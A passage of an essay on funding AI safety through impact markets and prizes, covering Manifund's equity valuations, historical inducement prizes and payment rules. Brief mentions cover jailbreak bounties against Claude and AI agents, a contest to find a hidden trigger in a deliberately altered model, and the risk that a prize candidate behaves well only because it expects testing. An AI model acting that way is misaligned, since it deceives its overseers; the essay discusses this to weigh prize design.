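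The stake is worth more than Manifund's whole $5.2 million regranting budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the $160 million. If Timaeus gets a fifth of the base, the stake falls just short. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* repeats the 53-fold figure to promote its regranting programme, arguing that a few big successes can prove such a programme's value. That may be a fair way to judge high-risk giving, but it depends heavily on the size of the biggest success, which here could plausibly be half or three times what Manifund reports.

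The $7.6 million is also only a paper value. Manifund imagines its regrantors selling their stake at the time of the merger and putting the money into new projects, but no one offered to buy it. Resolution describes Coefficient Giving as its sole initial funder, so one buyer set the price behind the calculation in a six-week process. Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, which suggests that the amount reflects what it planned to spend at least as much as what Coefficient Giving thought the work was worth.

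### Predicting impact or predicting funders

The main objection, which readers of Manifund's proposal quickly raised, is that high returns don't necessarily show that a donor is good at predicting impact. If an organisation's valuation comes from how much money it raises later, high returns show that the donor is good at predicting what other funders will support.

Investors in the next round set a startup's valuation too, so Manifund could reply that startups work the same way. One critic anticipated this reply and pointed out that the value of a company's shares ultimately depends on the money customers will pay it, and that a dollar of profit is worth the same from a grocery chain as from an AI company. An investor who is right about a company when everyone else is wrong can wait for the profits, but a nonprofit's donor in that position can only wait for other funders to change their minds.

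The critic adds that money is a poor measure of agreement among donors, because they want different things. An investor who chooses one company's shares over another's usually expects a better return. A donor who funds AI policy research over interpretability may think it does more good, or may have money set aside for policy. An earlier critic of impact certificates made a related point about resale, comparing it to John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which faces others will pick.

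Lightcone shows how hard these prices can be to interpret. Its valuation on the site has fallen in recent years because Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pulled back. The funder's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records $2.96 million over two years, including $370,000 as an "exit grant" for part of Lightcone's work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, claims in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that Dustin Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, which limited what its staff could support. Habryka has an obvious interest in this explanation, and the hosts call the interview one-sided. But the valuation would have fallen just as far whether the funder was protecting its reputation or had decided that Lightcone's work was not very good. Manifund suggests that an observer might see the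 low price as a chance to buy, but this makes sense only for a buyer with some other way of judging the work.

A large funder can move many prices at once. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz's foundation announced that it would leave a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Even a change this small for the foundation could sharply cut the valuation of every organisation that relied on it for those causes, regardless of how good its work was.

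A large funder can also raise the value of its own shares. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025. If Timaeus gets credit for $32 million in 2026, that stake grows to about $30 million, entirely because of Coefficient Giving's own grant. Smaller donors can do this to a lesser extent. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* praises the early grant to Timaeus for "providing strong signals to other funders". If the grant helped persuade those funders, part of the regrantors' return reflects their influence, and a well-known donor could earn high returns on mediocre projects because others followed with their own grants.

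Predicting Coefficient Giving's grants still has some value. If a small funder can identify in March the projects that Coefficient Giving will support in September, those teams can start six months earlier. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, told Manifund that its early funding let Timaeus start months sooner. But a market that rewards only these predictions gives donors no reason to look for good projects that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, will never fund, which most need another source of money.

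### What could anchor the price

Manifund's first reply is that fundraising is an imperfect signal of impact but still has some use, because large funders try to judge impact before they give. How much this helps depends on how much one trusts those funders, which in AI safety mostly means Coefficient Giving.

Manifund's second reply is that opinions about past work tend to converge. People usually know more about a project's value after ten years than when it began, though nobody can say exactly how much good it did. If research turns out to matter a decade later, Manifund expects the organisation's valuation to rise then. This is the best argument for impact equity, but it does not apply to the demonstration site, where prices change only when an organisation raises money. If a group published something important and then closed, its price would never rise again. For the price to rise,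 someone would have to want to buy the group's old shares, and a funder that bought them because the work proved valuable would be a retroactive funder, even if it had never promised to be one.

Manifund also proposes doing rough cost-effectiveness studies of the organisations and building markets around the estimates. This would be fairly straightforward for some charities. A reader of *What happened to impact markets* asked how a market would treat a health charity that saves one life for every 2,500 patients. If the charity treats 250,000 patients, it saves 100 lives. A funder willing to pay $5,000 per life would value that work at $500,000, and a tenth of the equity at $50,000. Traders would then bet on the number of patients and on whether the estimate of lives saved is accurate.

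AI safety has no such unit, but forecasts by the company FutureSearch show what a substitute might look like. FutureSearch estimates how likely various AI safety projects are to achieve a specific result with different amounts of funding, including none. For several policy groups, the result is that official documents cite their new work by the end of 2028. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, it is that two qualifying organisations publicly name its tools in an official evaluation. These results are easy to check, but they can miss much of what matters. FutureSearch notes that many labs already use Transluce's tools privately, which would not count.

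FutureSearch expects another small donation to the researchers from Timaeus to make little difference, because the Resolution grant has given them so much money. In Manifund's calculation, the same grant multiplies the value of Timaeus's equity. Both can be right, because equity measures the value of everything an organisation does, while a donor choosing where to give wants to know what the next dollar will add. Manifund accepts this distinction, writing that the first donation to MATS was worth far more than one today. A high equity price is therefore a reason to admire the early donors, and perhaps to give them more money to invest, but not necessarily a reason to give to the organisation.

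A sudden large increase in funding would make the prices even harder to interpret. Another critic of the proposal pointed out that in an ordinary market, more investors competing for the same company get less equity for each dollar. Manifund replied that this would happen here too. A charity that used to sell 20% of its impact for $1 million might sell it for $5 million, or sell a smaller share for $2 million. The critic still objected that a nonprofit cannot always make good use of five times as much money, and that if the shares have no value apart from what donors say they are worth, the charity has little basis for choosing between the two offers.

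Cost-effectiveness studies would give prices some basis, though traders would then be trying to predict the evaluator's next estimate. That would be an improvement if the evaluator published its reasoning and others could check it, as Manifund says it wants to do. Manifund plans to publish many spreadsheets, as the charity evaluator GiveWell did in its early years, and may compare funds that give to AI safety before comparing the projects they support.

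Manifund also hopes to let people trade impact equity with charity dollars or play money. Bids and offers would then set prices instead of the fixed rule, so someone who thinks Lightcone is undervalued could buy its shares. Manifund's staff think the best test would be for charities to raise real money this way, which would show whether they found funding more easily and whether anyone wanted to trade the shares afterwards.

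## Prizes and other payments for results

The sponsor of an inducement prize decides what a project is worth before anyone starts, whereas in an impact market buyers and sellers work this out. The sponsor promises money to whoever first meets a stated target, or to whoever does best by a deadline, and usually owes nothing if no one qualifies.

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed partial payment until 1773 (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*). Prize entrants have to trust the sponsor to pay, just as investors in impact certificates have to trust a retroactive funder.

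### Other ways to pay for results

Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prize, honour work that people have already done. A physicist may hope to win a Nobel Prize, but the committee doesn't set a target in advance.

A bounty is a smaller reward for a narrow task, and the sponsor may pay it many times. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the safeguards on a demonstration version of Claude. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels and shared $55,000.

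An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product, or to top up its price, if it meets a set standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. They topped up the price of early doses for poor countries, and manufacturers agreed to sell later doses cheaply. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. Rethink Priorities, a research group, discusses criticisms of the commitment, including high costs, little competition among manufacturers and a failure to speed up research.

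In a patent buyout, a government buys the patent on a finished invention and lets everyone use it. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed setting the price by auction. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, describes his scheme in a survey of prize research. Rival companies bid for the patent, and the government pays the inventor the value the bids suggest, plus a markup for the wider benefit to society. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent, so companies have a reason to bid honestly. The usual historical example of a buyout is France's purchase of Louis Daguerre's photographic process in 1839. But Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, points out that Daguerre never had a French patent and had lobbied the government for support.

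A social impact bond is a contract in which investors pay for a social programme and a government or other funder repays them with a profit if the programme meets agreed targets. The first one raised £5 million in 2010 to help men leaving Peterborough prison in England avoid reoffending. Reoffending fell by 9% compared with similar prisoners elsewhere, beating the 7.5% target, and investors got their money back plus about 3% a year. This is close to a retroactive impact market, except that the parties agree on the payer, the measure and the payment before the programme starts.

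### How an XPRIZE works

XPRIZE is a nonprofit that designs large prizes and finds donors to fund them. Its first, the Ansari XPRIZE, offered $10 million in 1996 to the first private team to build a reusable three-person spacecraft and fly it to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Teams could use any technology, but at least 90% of their funding had to come from private sources. According to *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011), the organisers wanted a prize large enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract the big aerospace companies.

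Judging the $100 million XPRIZE Carbon Removal, which the Musk Foundation funded, took more judgment than checking whether a spacecraft had flown twice. The 20 finalists had a year to show that they could remove carbon dioxide at a scale of 1,000 tonnes (XPRIZE, 2025). They also had to estimate their costs at a million tonnes and show a credible path to a billion. XPRIZE recruits expert judges who are independent of both the XPRIZE Foundation and the sponsor, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Meet the Judges of XPRIZE Carbon Removal*.

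Teams competing for prizes mostly finance themselves. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) used interviews with teams and organisers, surveys and observation of the main events to study the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, a $10 million contest for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, largely with money from team members, friends and family. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. In Scientific American's *Are XPRIZEs the Future of Scientific Discovery and Exploration?*, a writer who followed the contest recalls that most entrants lost money, and that one couple building a car in an Illinois barn spent about $125,000.

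Many entrants told Murray's team that they cared about publicity, new markets or having fun, and winning wasn't a major motive for many of them. XPRIZE therefore had to hold public races as well as pay prize money. It also had to change the rules midway, splitting the contest into two divisions and adding two races.

Prizes cost more to run than the purse alone. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had $24 million for its 2007 contest for driverless vehicles, of which $3.5 million was prize money. Another $12 million was seed funding for promising teams, up to $1 million each, which according to Kay helped some of the best performers stay in the contest.

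### What three XPRIZEs achieved

SpaceShipOne won the Ansari prize on October 4, 2004. Its builder, Scaled Composites, had spent about $30 million to win $10 million, but Virgin Galactic soon licensed the technology for space tourism. XPRIZE's *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry* puts the total spending of all 26 teams at more than $100 million. Kay found that only three of the teams made any kind of test flight and only the winner attempted the prize.

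XPRIZE's estimate of the size of the industry it launched has grown since that title was written. XPRIZE now gives two figures on the same page, $469 billion and $496 billion. It counts SpaceX and Blue Origin among the companies the prize sparked, though both started before anyone had won it.

The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, had no winner. CBS News' *Google Lunar XPRIZE Competition Ends After 10 Years, With No Winner* reports that to win, a team had to land a craft on the Moon, move it at least 500 metres and send back images. The grand prize was $20 million of a $30 million total. In January 2018, XPRIZE announced that none of the five finalists would launch by the deadline that March, and blamed difficulties with fundraising, technology and regulation. It had already paid more than $5 million for milestones. One finalist, the Israeli team SpaceIL, reached the Moon in 2019 but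 crashed.

The carbon removal prize drew 1,334 teams. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize for spreading crushed basalt on farmland in India, where the rock absorbs carbon dioxide as it weathers. Three runners-up shared $28 million, and two teams that nearly met the requirements received $1 million each. The other $20 million had gone to student teams and early demonstrations. XPRIZE (2026) reports that its 136 leading teams removed 243,552 tonnes of carbon dioxide during the contest and sold credits for almost 9.5 million tonnes, including removal they have yet to carry out.

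### Why team spending is a weak measure

Advocates of prizes often divide what the teams spent by the purse. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari prize spent more than $100 million on research, a ratio of more than ten. This ratio measures cost rather than return, so it would have been just as high if every spacecraft had failed. The Google Lunar teams raised at least $300 million, ten times the purse, and none of them launched in time.

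The ratio also includes any spending that would have happened without the prize. If the Ansari teams would have spent $70 million anyway, the prize brought in only $30 million, three times the purse. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the research, describes estimating what would have happened without a prize as the fundamental problem in judging it.

XPRIZE claims a "33x" return on its carbon removal prize because participating companies raised $3.3 billion during and after the contest. But XPRIZE says in the same announcement that the prize helped bring about more than $300 million of research that "may not have occurred otherwise", which is only three times the purse. Investors had other reasons to back these companies, such as a 2022 promise by a group organised by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe to buy $925 million of carbon removal by 2030. Still, over half of the teams formed after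 the contest opened, which suggests that the prize did draw in new people.

In AI safety, a high ratio of entrants' spending to prize money could even be a drawback. Space and carbon removal companies can raise money from investors who hope for profits, but safety nonprofits would mostly rely on grants to enter a contest. If they spent ten times the prize money in total, donors would be paying for all the failed entries as well as the prize, and pull funding would lose most of its main financial advantage.

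### When economists favour prizes

In 1983, Brian Wright set out the standard comparison of patents, prizes and research contracts. According to Challenge Works, in his model contracts or grants work best when the work is predictable and likely to succeed, because the funder can pay someone to do it. Prizes work best when the problem is moderately hard, the funder knows what a solution would be worth, and capable researchers are scarce or hard to identify. Patents work best when inventors know more than the funder about an invention's value, because a patent ties their profits to what customers will pay.

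A prize can attract too many teams. Suppose a solution is worth $1.2 million, the sponsor offers the full amount, and each team spends $100,000 for an independent 20% chance of success. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to win.

| Teams | Total spending | Chance that someone succeeds | Each team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | $500,000 | 67% | 13.4% |
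| 10 | $1 million | 89% | 8.9% |

The tenth team can expect to win about $107,000, so it has a reason to enter. But its entry raises the chance of a solution by only 2.7 percentage points, which is worth about $32,000. The other $75,000 or so is money that the other nine teams could have expected to win if it had stayed out.

The example leaves out that some solutions are better than others. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues studied 9,661 software contests and found that adding competitors lowered average performance but made an exceptionally good entry more likely. Having more competitors improved results on difficult problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, but worsened them on simpler problems.

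How the sponsor divides the money matters too. Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons randomly assigned entrants in a software contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or the same sum split among the ten best proposals. About a third of entrants submitted something under each rule, and average quality was similar. But judges rated teams' proposals about 25% more novel under the single prize, an increase not seen among people working alone.

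### What the historical record shows

The best-known evidence that prizes increase innovation comes from the farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. Brunt and colleagues collected details of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents. The society announced its prizes a year in advance, so the researchers could check whether patenting rose in the categories the society had chosen.

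From 1856 to 1872, the Royal Agricultural Society of England rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so its choice of categories didn't depend on where inventors were already making progress. In those years, each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category and 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they were valuable. Doubling the prize money raised patenting by less than 1%. Cash awards averaged only about a third of the price of one machine, and a medal was good advertising.

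Challenge Works overstates the study by presenting it as establishing that prizes cause innovation. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect on the number of patents. Even in the rotation years, the effect of medals became less certain once they also accounted for cash awards. The researchers acknowledge that inventors could have held back finished machines until their category came round, but they checked whether inventors were switching from other kinds of machines and found no sign of it.

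The evidence that prizes attract entrants is stronger. Brunt and colleagues estimated in a 2011 paper that doubling the number of cash awards brought in 23% more entrants. Challenge Works gives the figure as 33%, citing the version published in 2012.

Prizes worked much less well for the Royal Society of Arts, which offered 5,932 of them between 1754 and 1782 but paid out about a third. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) compared several thousand of the society's prizes with patent records. The society refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors usually patented anything valuable instead of competing for a prize. Members also complained that the judges favoured friends and people with influential supporters. The society eventually gave up on prizes and lobbied for stronger patents.

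The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize, which may explain much of the difference. Modern XPRIZE winners usually keep their patents too. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) argues that combining the two makes sense because a sponsor can't specify everything it wants in advance. The prize gives the team a reason to meet the stated target, and the hope of sales gives it a reason to care about everything else, such as ease of use.

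### Prizes in AI safety so far

Paul Christiano, who proposed impact certificates in 2014, helped run one of the first AI safety contests, the AI Alignment Prize, in 2017. It was for new work on making AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 his Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, even when people couldn't check its answer. The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, was for tasks on which language models did worse as they got bigger. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan paid people to trick AI agents into breaking their rules.

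| Contest | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round, 2017 | $15,000 paid | More than 40 entries and six winners |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022 | $274,000 paid | 197 entries, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | $250,000 offered, $55,000 paid | Eleven third prizes, but no first or second prizes |
| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 offered | 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of them successful |

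More recently, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had altered to misbehave. In the AI Worldviews Contest, some entrants sold shares in their possible winnings.

Together, the four contests in the table, Anthropic's 2025 bounty, and the Jane Street contest add up to only about $620,000, roughly a tenth of what Manifund gave in 2025 alone. Larger prizes may come from government. The Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would have the National Science Foundation run contests with prizes of at least $1 million each, though these would be for AI in general rather than safety specifically.

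The contests to break AI systems produced the clearest results, because a judge can see at once whether someone has gotten a model to reveal forbidden information. The Alignment Research Center received many useful ideas but no solution, and had to pay experts to work through 197 proposals. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize found real failures, but when researchers at Google tried the eleven winning tasks on larger models, performance kept getting worse on only four.

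### Which safety goals can have a target

Prizes for finding problems are much easier to design than prizes for solving them, because one successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, while a system that has withstood a thousand attacks may still be unsafe.

In his July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney is most hopeful about prizes for hardware that checks how companies use their computing power, because engineers can specify what a device must do. He doubts that anyone could write a detailed target for solving alignment, and thinks policy work is probably a poor fit for prizes. The table lists four targets based on his suggestions and, for each, a way an entry could meet the target without achieving its purpose.

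| Goal | Possible target | How an entry could miss the point |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how data centres use their chips | A device, below a set cost, that lets chips run AI models but not train them | It passes the test, but a determined owner can get round it |
| Controlling an untrustworthy model | A weaker model that catches a set share of its harmful actions | It has learned the quirks of the model used in the test |
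| Understanding what happens inside models | Finding a trigger that the organisers have hidden | The method doesn't work on bad behaviour that nobody planted |
| Alignment as a whole | A varied panel of experts agrees that someone has solved it | The entry appeals to the panel's existing views |

Sponsors can make targets harder to game by testing entries on models the teams have never seen, or by holding back half the prize money until outside experts have spent six months trying to defeat the winning entry. Both take time and expert attention, which AI safety funders are already short of.

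Gaming is a bigger danger in AI safety than in most fields where sponsors have used prizes. A spaceship company that wins a prize still has to satisfy passengers, so it has reason to care about qualities the rules left out. Galasso and colleagues argue that this incentive makes a prize workable even when its target is incomplete. A safety nonprofit usually has no customers, so the rules have to cover almost everything the sponsor wants.

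*Proposal for an AI safety prize*, an earlier plan for a contest of this kind, shows how hard that is. It would reward a highly capable AI system that appeared aligned for at least three months. Its author accepts that this would leave alignment "indicated, but not proven". A system that behaved well only because it expected to be tested could win.

A 2026 proposal is for an AI safety prize of at least $100 million, modelled on XPRIZE. The target is meant to be hard to reach but easy to check, though the proposal doesn't name one. XPRIZE could spend that much on carbon removal because it could measure the result in tonnes. Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, but thinks a single prize at the end would be a poor way to reward progress that will probably come in small steps. For the computing hardware, he suggests an advance market commitment to buy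 a set number of devices. That seems a better use of $100 million, since buyers could keep testing the devices as they arrived and the sponsor would not have to risk all the money on one contest.

Delaney also argues that prizes suit donors whose wealth is growing quickly with AI, because they can invest the money until someone wins. If it doubles by then, they can pay twice as much. A reader replied that a team with the same investment opportunities would value £2 million in a year no more highly than £1 million today. The delay helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the team does.

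Most safety researchers couldn't afford to wait for prize money. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants, as DARPA did when it gave promising teams seed funding. He also recommends smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share their findings. Teams competing for one large prize have a reason to keep useful findings secret.

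## Where a prize ends and an impact market begins

Prizes and retroactive impact markets both pay for results, and the people who run them don't always distinguish between the two. Manifund, for example, lists the rounds it has run through an impact market under the heading "Prize rounds". In their usual forms, prizes and impact markets differ on four points.

| | Typical inducement prize | Typical retroactive impact market |
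|---|---|---|
| Does the sponsor fix a target in advance? | Yes, such as two flights to 100 kilometres | No, only a broad area of work |
| Who gets paid? | The first or best entries, in set amounts | Every project the funder values, in proportion to its value |
| Who finances the work? | The team, with any backers it can find | Investors who buy shares in the project |
| Can the team sell its claim to the payment? | Usually not | Yes, and the buyer can sell it again |

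A prize does not need a fixed target, and it can pay many entries according to their value. An impact market must let outsiders finance the work by buying a claim to the later payment.

### What is essential and what is only usual

Many prizes, such as the Nobel Prize and the AI Alignment Prize, have no fixed target, while an impact market can have a precise one. For example, a funder could promise $1 million for a working interpretability tool, and investors could buy shares in a team that tries to build it.

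Payment by rank doesn't reliably separate prizes from impact markets either. In 2023 Scott Alexander ran an impact market for forecasting projects with a fixed pot of money. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* gives an example in which the judges value three projects in the ratio 7:2:1, so the projects receive $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Because the pot is fixed, each payment also depends on how well the other projects do, as in a contest. If the best project had been half as good, the second would have received about $6,150 for the same work. According to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs*, the funders in Alexander's 2024 round planned to judge each project by the criteria they use for grants, so its rank would not matter.

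A team that can't sell a claim to the future payment has to live on savings, grants or another job until the money arrives. If it can sell one, an investor can pay for the work and take on the risk of failure, and the sale puts a price on the project. Resale is useful but not essential, because the team would still have the money it needed to start even if every investor had to hold their claim until the funder decided whether to pay.

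A funder can use a prize to decide who gets paid, an impact market to let other people own part of the payment, or both.

### Prizes with no investors

In *Impact Markets*, Alexander describes a funder that announces it will give money to good things it likes, with no certificates or investors. He calls this "really just equivalent to giving prizes" and objects that it doesn't help anyone start a project. At best, he thinks, it encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

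In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a payment of this kind, giving the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity's survival. This was a prize, although nobody had set a target or entered a competition. Schukraft (2023) notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament. Whoever funded it took the risk but had no claim to the $75,000.

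One more rule could have made it part of an impact market. Alexander imagines a funder that regularly awards $1 million to people who have fought malaria, then announces that if they have sold a certificate for their work, the money will go to whoever holds it. The judging and the amount stay the same, but a biologist could now raise money from an investor who hopes to receive the award. Alexander thinks this would probably work, but slowly, and the funder would first have to give many prizes for work that people would have done anyway.

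### A prize team with a rich backer

SpaceShipOne won the Ansari XPRIZE in 2004. Its designer, Burt Rutan, said that its investor, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, put up all the money. Infospigot's *X Prize News* (2004), a blog post about the award, cites Rutan's remark that the $10 million prize recovered 40% of what Allen had spent. Allen and Rutan owned the project through a joint venture, Mojave Aerospace Ventures, which received the prize.

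Much like an investor in an impact market, Allen paid early and owned part of the company that would collect the money. Austin Chen has since suggested something similar for AI safety in comments on *What happened to impact markets*. Founders would set up ordinary companies instead of nonprofits, small funders would buy shares, and a large funder would later pay the companies prizes for good work. A reader replied that this was close to what they had always imagined an impact market to be, "just with a different legal framework".

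The reader is right about Chen's proposal, but Allen and Rutan's arrangement was a single private deal. Other investors couldn't offer better terms, and a designer who didn't know a billionaire couldn't have raised money this way. Besides a claim to the prize, Allen bought rights to the technology, which Virgin Galactic later paid to license. That helps explain why he spent so much more than the prize was worth. An investor in an AI safety nonprofit usually has no such second source of income, so the expected payment has to cover the whole risk.

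### A market for one group of projects

Another reader of *What happened to impact markets* worried that investors would stay away unless they trusted a funder to pay for good work. The reader suggested a smaller market, such as one open only to graduates of a particular fellowship. Chen thought this was reasonable, "though at some point it devolves into a prize". He hopes that impact markets will eventually become a single system for judging and rewarding good work in every field, much as dollars can flow anywhere in the world economy.

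Chen is only half right about the smaller market. It is still an impact market if the graduates can sell shares to investors, however few graduates there are. Alexander's 2023 round was open only to forecasting projects, and investors still bought shares in them.

A narrow market does give up the comparison between fields. A sponsor that sets aside $1 million for one fellowship's graduates has already decided how much to spend on their work, just as the sponsor of a prize does. Share prices can help divide the money among the graduates, but nobody can use them to tell whether it would have done more good in biosecurity. This is a serious loss for Chen's larger plan, but it hardly matters to a funder that only wants to find the best graduates. The graduates' projects are also easier to judge because they are alike.

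### Shares in an essay contest

In 2023 Manifund added an impact market to an ordinary prize, Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. The Future Fund had started the contest, and Open Philanthropy set up its own version after the fund closed. Open Philanthropy's version offered $225,000 in six prizes: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000.

Entrants chose between two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as capable as people: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely it was, if AGI arrived by 2070, that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* gave two thirds of the score for changing a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the concepts. Open Philanthropy published the judges' estimates so that entrants would know their views. The estimates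 for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund, announced in *Manifund x AI Worldviews* (2023) that authors could sell shares in any prize money they won. In Manifund's example, Alice writes an essay and offers 20% of her winnings at a valuation of $5,000, and Bob buys that share for $1,000. The essay wins a third prize of $25,000, so Alice pays Bob $5,000 and keeps $20,000.

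Bob's claim was on Alice, not on Open Philanthropy. The contest rules barred winners from transferring a prize without the sponsor's permission. Open Philanthropy allowed authors to sell a share of their future earnings, but it was not a partner in Manifund's market and would have paid any prize to Alice. There was no auction, and according to Manifund's *AI Worldviews*, authors and investors could start trading immediately at any price they liked.

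#### What a share was worth

Manifund advised authors to ask for no more than they expected to win on average. It gave the example of an author with a 5% chance at each of the three levels of prize:

5% × $50,000 + 5% × $37,500 + 5% × $25,000 = $5,625

This was the most that such an author's whole claim was worth, and Manifund suggested starting at about $5,000. If Alice had these chances, Bob's 20% would have been worth $1,125 on average, a 12.5% return on his $1,000.

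The main benefit for authors was hedging. Critics of earlier contests in the effective altruism community had complained that the prizes dropped off too steeply, so people who wrote useful essays that didn't win got nothing. Alice sold a fifth of her claim to a possible prize for $1,000. She ended up with $21,000 instead of $25,000, but she would have kept the $1,000 even if she had lost.

Authors and investors could also trade because they disagreed about an essay's chance of winning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander gives the example of an author who sees a 10% chance of winning $50,000, and so values the essay at $5,000. A buyer who thinks the chance is 20% values it at $10,000. If they trade at $7,500, each expects to gain $2,500.

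To get the market started, Manifund offered to buy 5% of every good-faith entry for $50, which valued each essay at $1,000. That price was low. With 135 submissions, the average entry was worth $1,667, and 5% of it was worth $83. If every author had accepted, Manifund would have spent $6,750 and received $11,250. But strong authors had little reason to accept, since the author with a 5% chance at each level would have sold a share worth $281 for $50.

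#### What was traded and won

Manifund posted some promising essays itself and invited investors to bid for shares, which the authors could then claim and sell. The account that held these certificates, *AI Worldviews*, still lists seven that no author has claimed, and its only recorded trade is a 30-cent test. Authors created certificates for five other essays themselves. None of the five won a prize, so anyone who bought shares in them lost the money, and any author who sold some was better off for selling.

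One of the seven unclaimed essays, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* by Alex Bates, won a third prize of $25,000. Bates could have accepted Manifund's offer of $50 for a share that would have paid Manifund $1,250.

In its review of 2023, Manifund calls the round "kind of a flop" and rates it two out of ten. Its staff had contacted the contest's organiser too late to arrange an official partnership, and most of the essayists they approached did not want a certificate. Manifund also questioned whether essays suit impact markets, because the investment comes after the work is done. Authors could post an idea and use investors' offers to decide whether to write it up, but Manifund asked them not to accept any money until they were sure they would enter. The contest also accepted essays published as early as September 2022, months before the shares went on sale. Investors could insure these authors against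 losing, but could hardly have made their essays possible.

Investors could not easily have profited from good judgment either. Schukraft, who organised the contest, wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. An investor who recognised an excellent essay still had to guess whether these judges would pick it. With six prizes for 135 entries, a small difference in the judges' opinions could decide whether a share paid thousands of dollars or nothing.

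### Five teams building the same tool

Paying only the winner makes more sense when several teams are trying to produce the same thing. The interpretability tool in the earlier example costs $100,000 to attempt, has a 20% chance of success and is worth $1 million to the funder. If five rival teams try to build it and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

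The funder could offer a single $1 million prize, with each successful team equally likely to win it. Or it could promise to pay $1 million for every success.

| | One $1 million prize | $1 million for every success |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one tool | 67% | 67% |
| Expected payment to each team | $134,000 | $200,000 |
| Funder's expected cost | $672,000 | $1 million |
| Share each team must sell to an investor who wants a 25% return | 93% | 62.5% |

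Both offers give the funder the same chance of getting a tool, but promising to pay for every success costs $328,000 more on average. All of the extra money goes to duplicates, which the funder gets when two or more teams succeed, as happens 26% of the time. If each duplicate is worth $100,000 to the funder, the extra $328,000 buys about $33,000 of value on average.

The promise also puts no limit on the number of teams. With a single prize, a sixth team would cut each team's expected payment to $123,000. An investor who wants a 25% return needs $125,000, so the sixth team would struggle to raise money. If the funder pays for every success, the sixtieth team is as good an investment as the first, and each team adds $200,000 to the funder's expected cost.

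The conclusion changes if the tools do different jobs. If each finds problems that the others miss, a second success might be worth another $1 million. Paying for every success would then be fair, while a single prize would leave some valuable work unpaid and discourage teams from attempting it. Even when tools do the same job, having more than one may be worthwhile because researchers could check them against each other. The funder needs to know how well the projects can substitute for one another before choosing a payment rule.

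Grants would be cheaper than either offer if the funder already knew these five teams. It could fund all five attempts for $500,000, or fund one team at a time and stop after the first success. Funding them one at a time would take 3.4 grants on average and cost about $336,000, half as much as the single prize, for the same 67% chance of success. But five attempts in a row could take years.

### How to price a second tool

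Paul Christiano's rule for certificates is that a buyer should pay what it would have paid to make the work happen. This is hard to apply when two of the five teams succeed. A funder that already had one tool would have paid only $100,000 for another, but each team can claim that its tool is the one worth $1 million. Together the two tools are worth $1.1 million, and there are at least three ways to pay for them.

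| Rule | Payment when two teams succeed | Expected payment to each of the five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the first team in full and later ones $100,000 | $1 million and $100,000 | $141,000 |
| Divide the total value equally | $550,000 each | $141,000 |
| Pay each team for what the funder would lose without its tool | $100,000 each | $94,000 |

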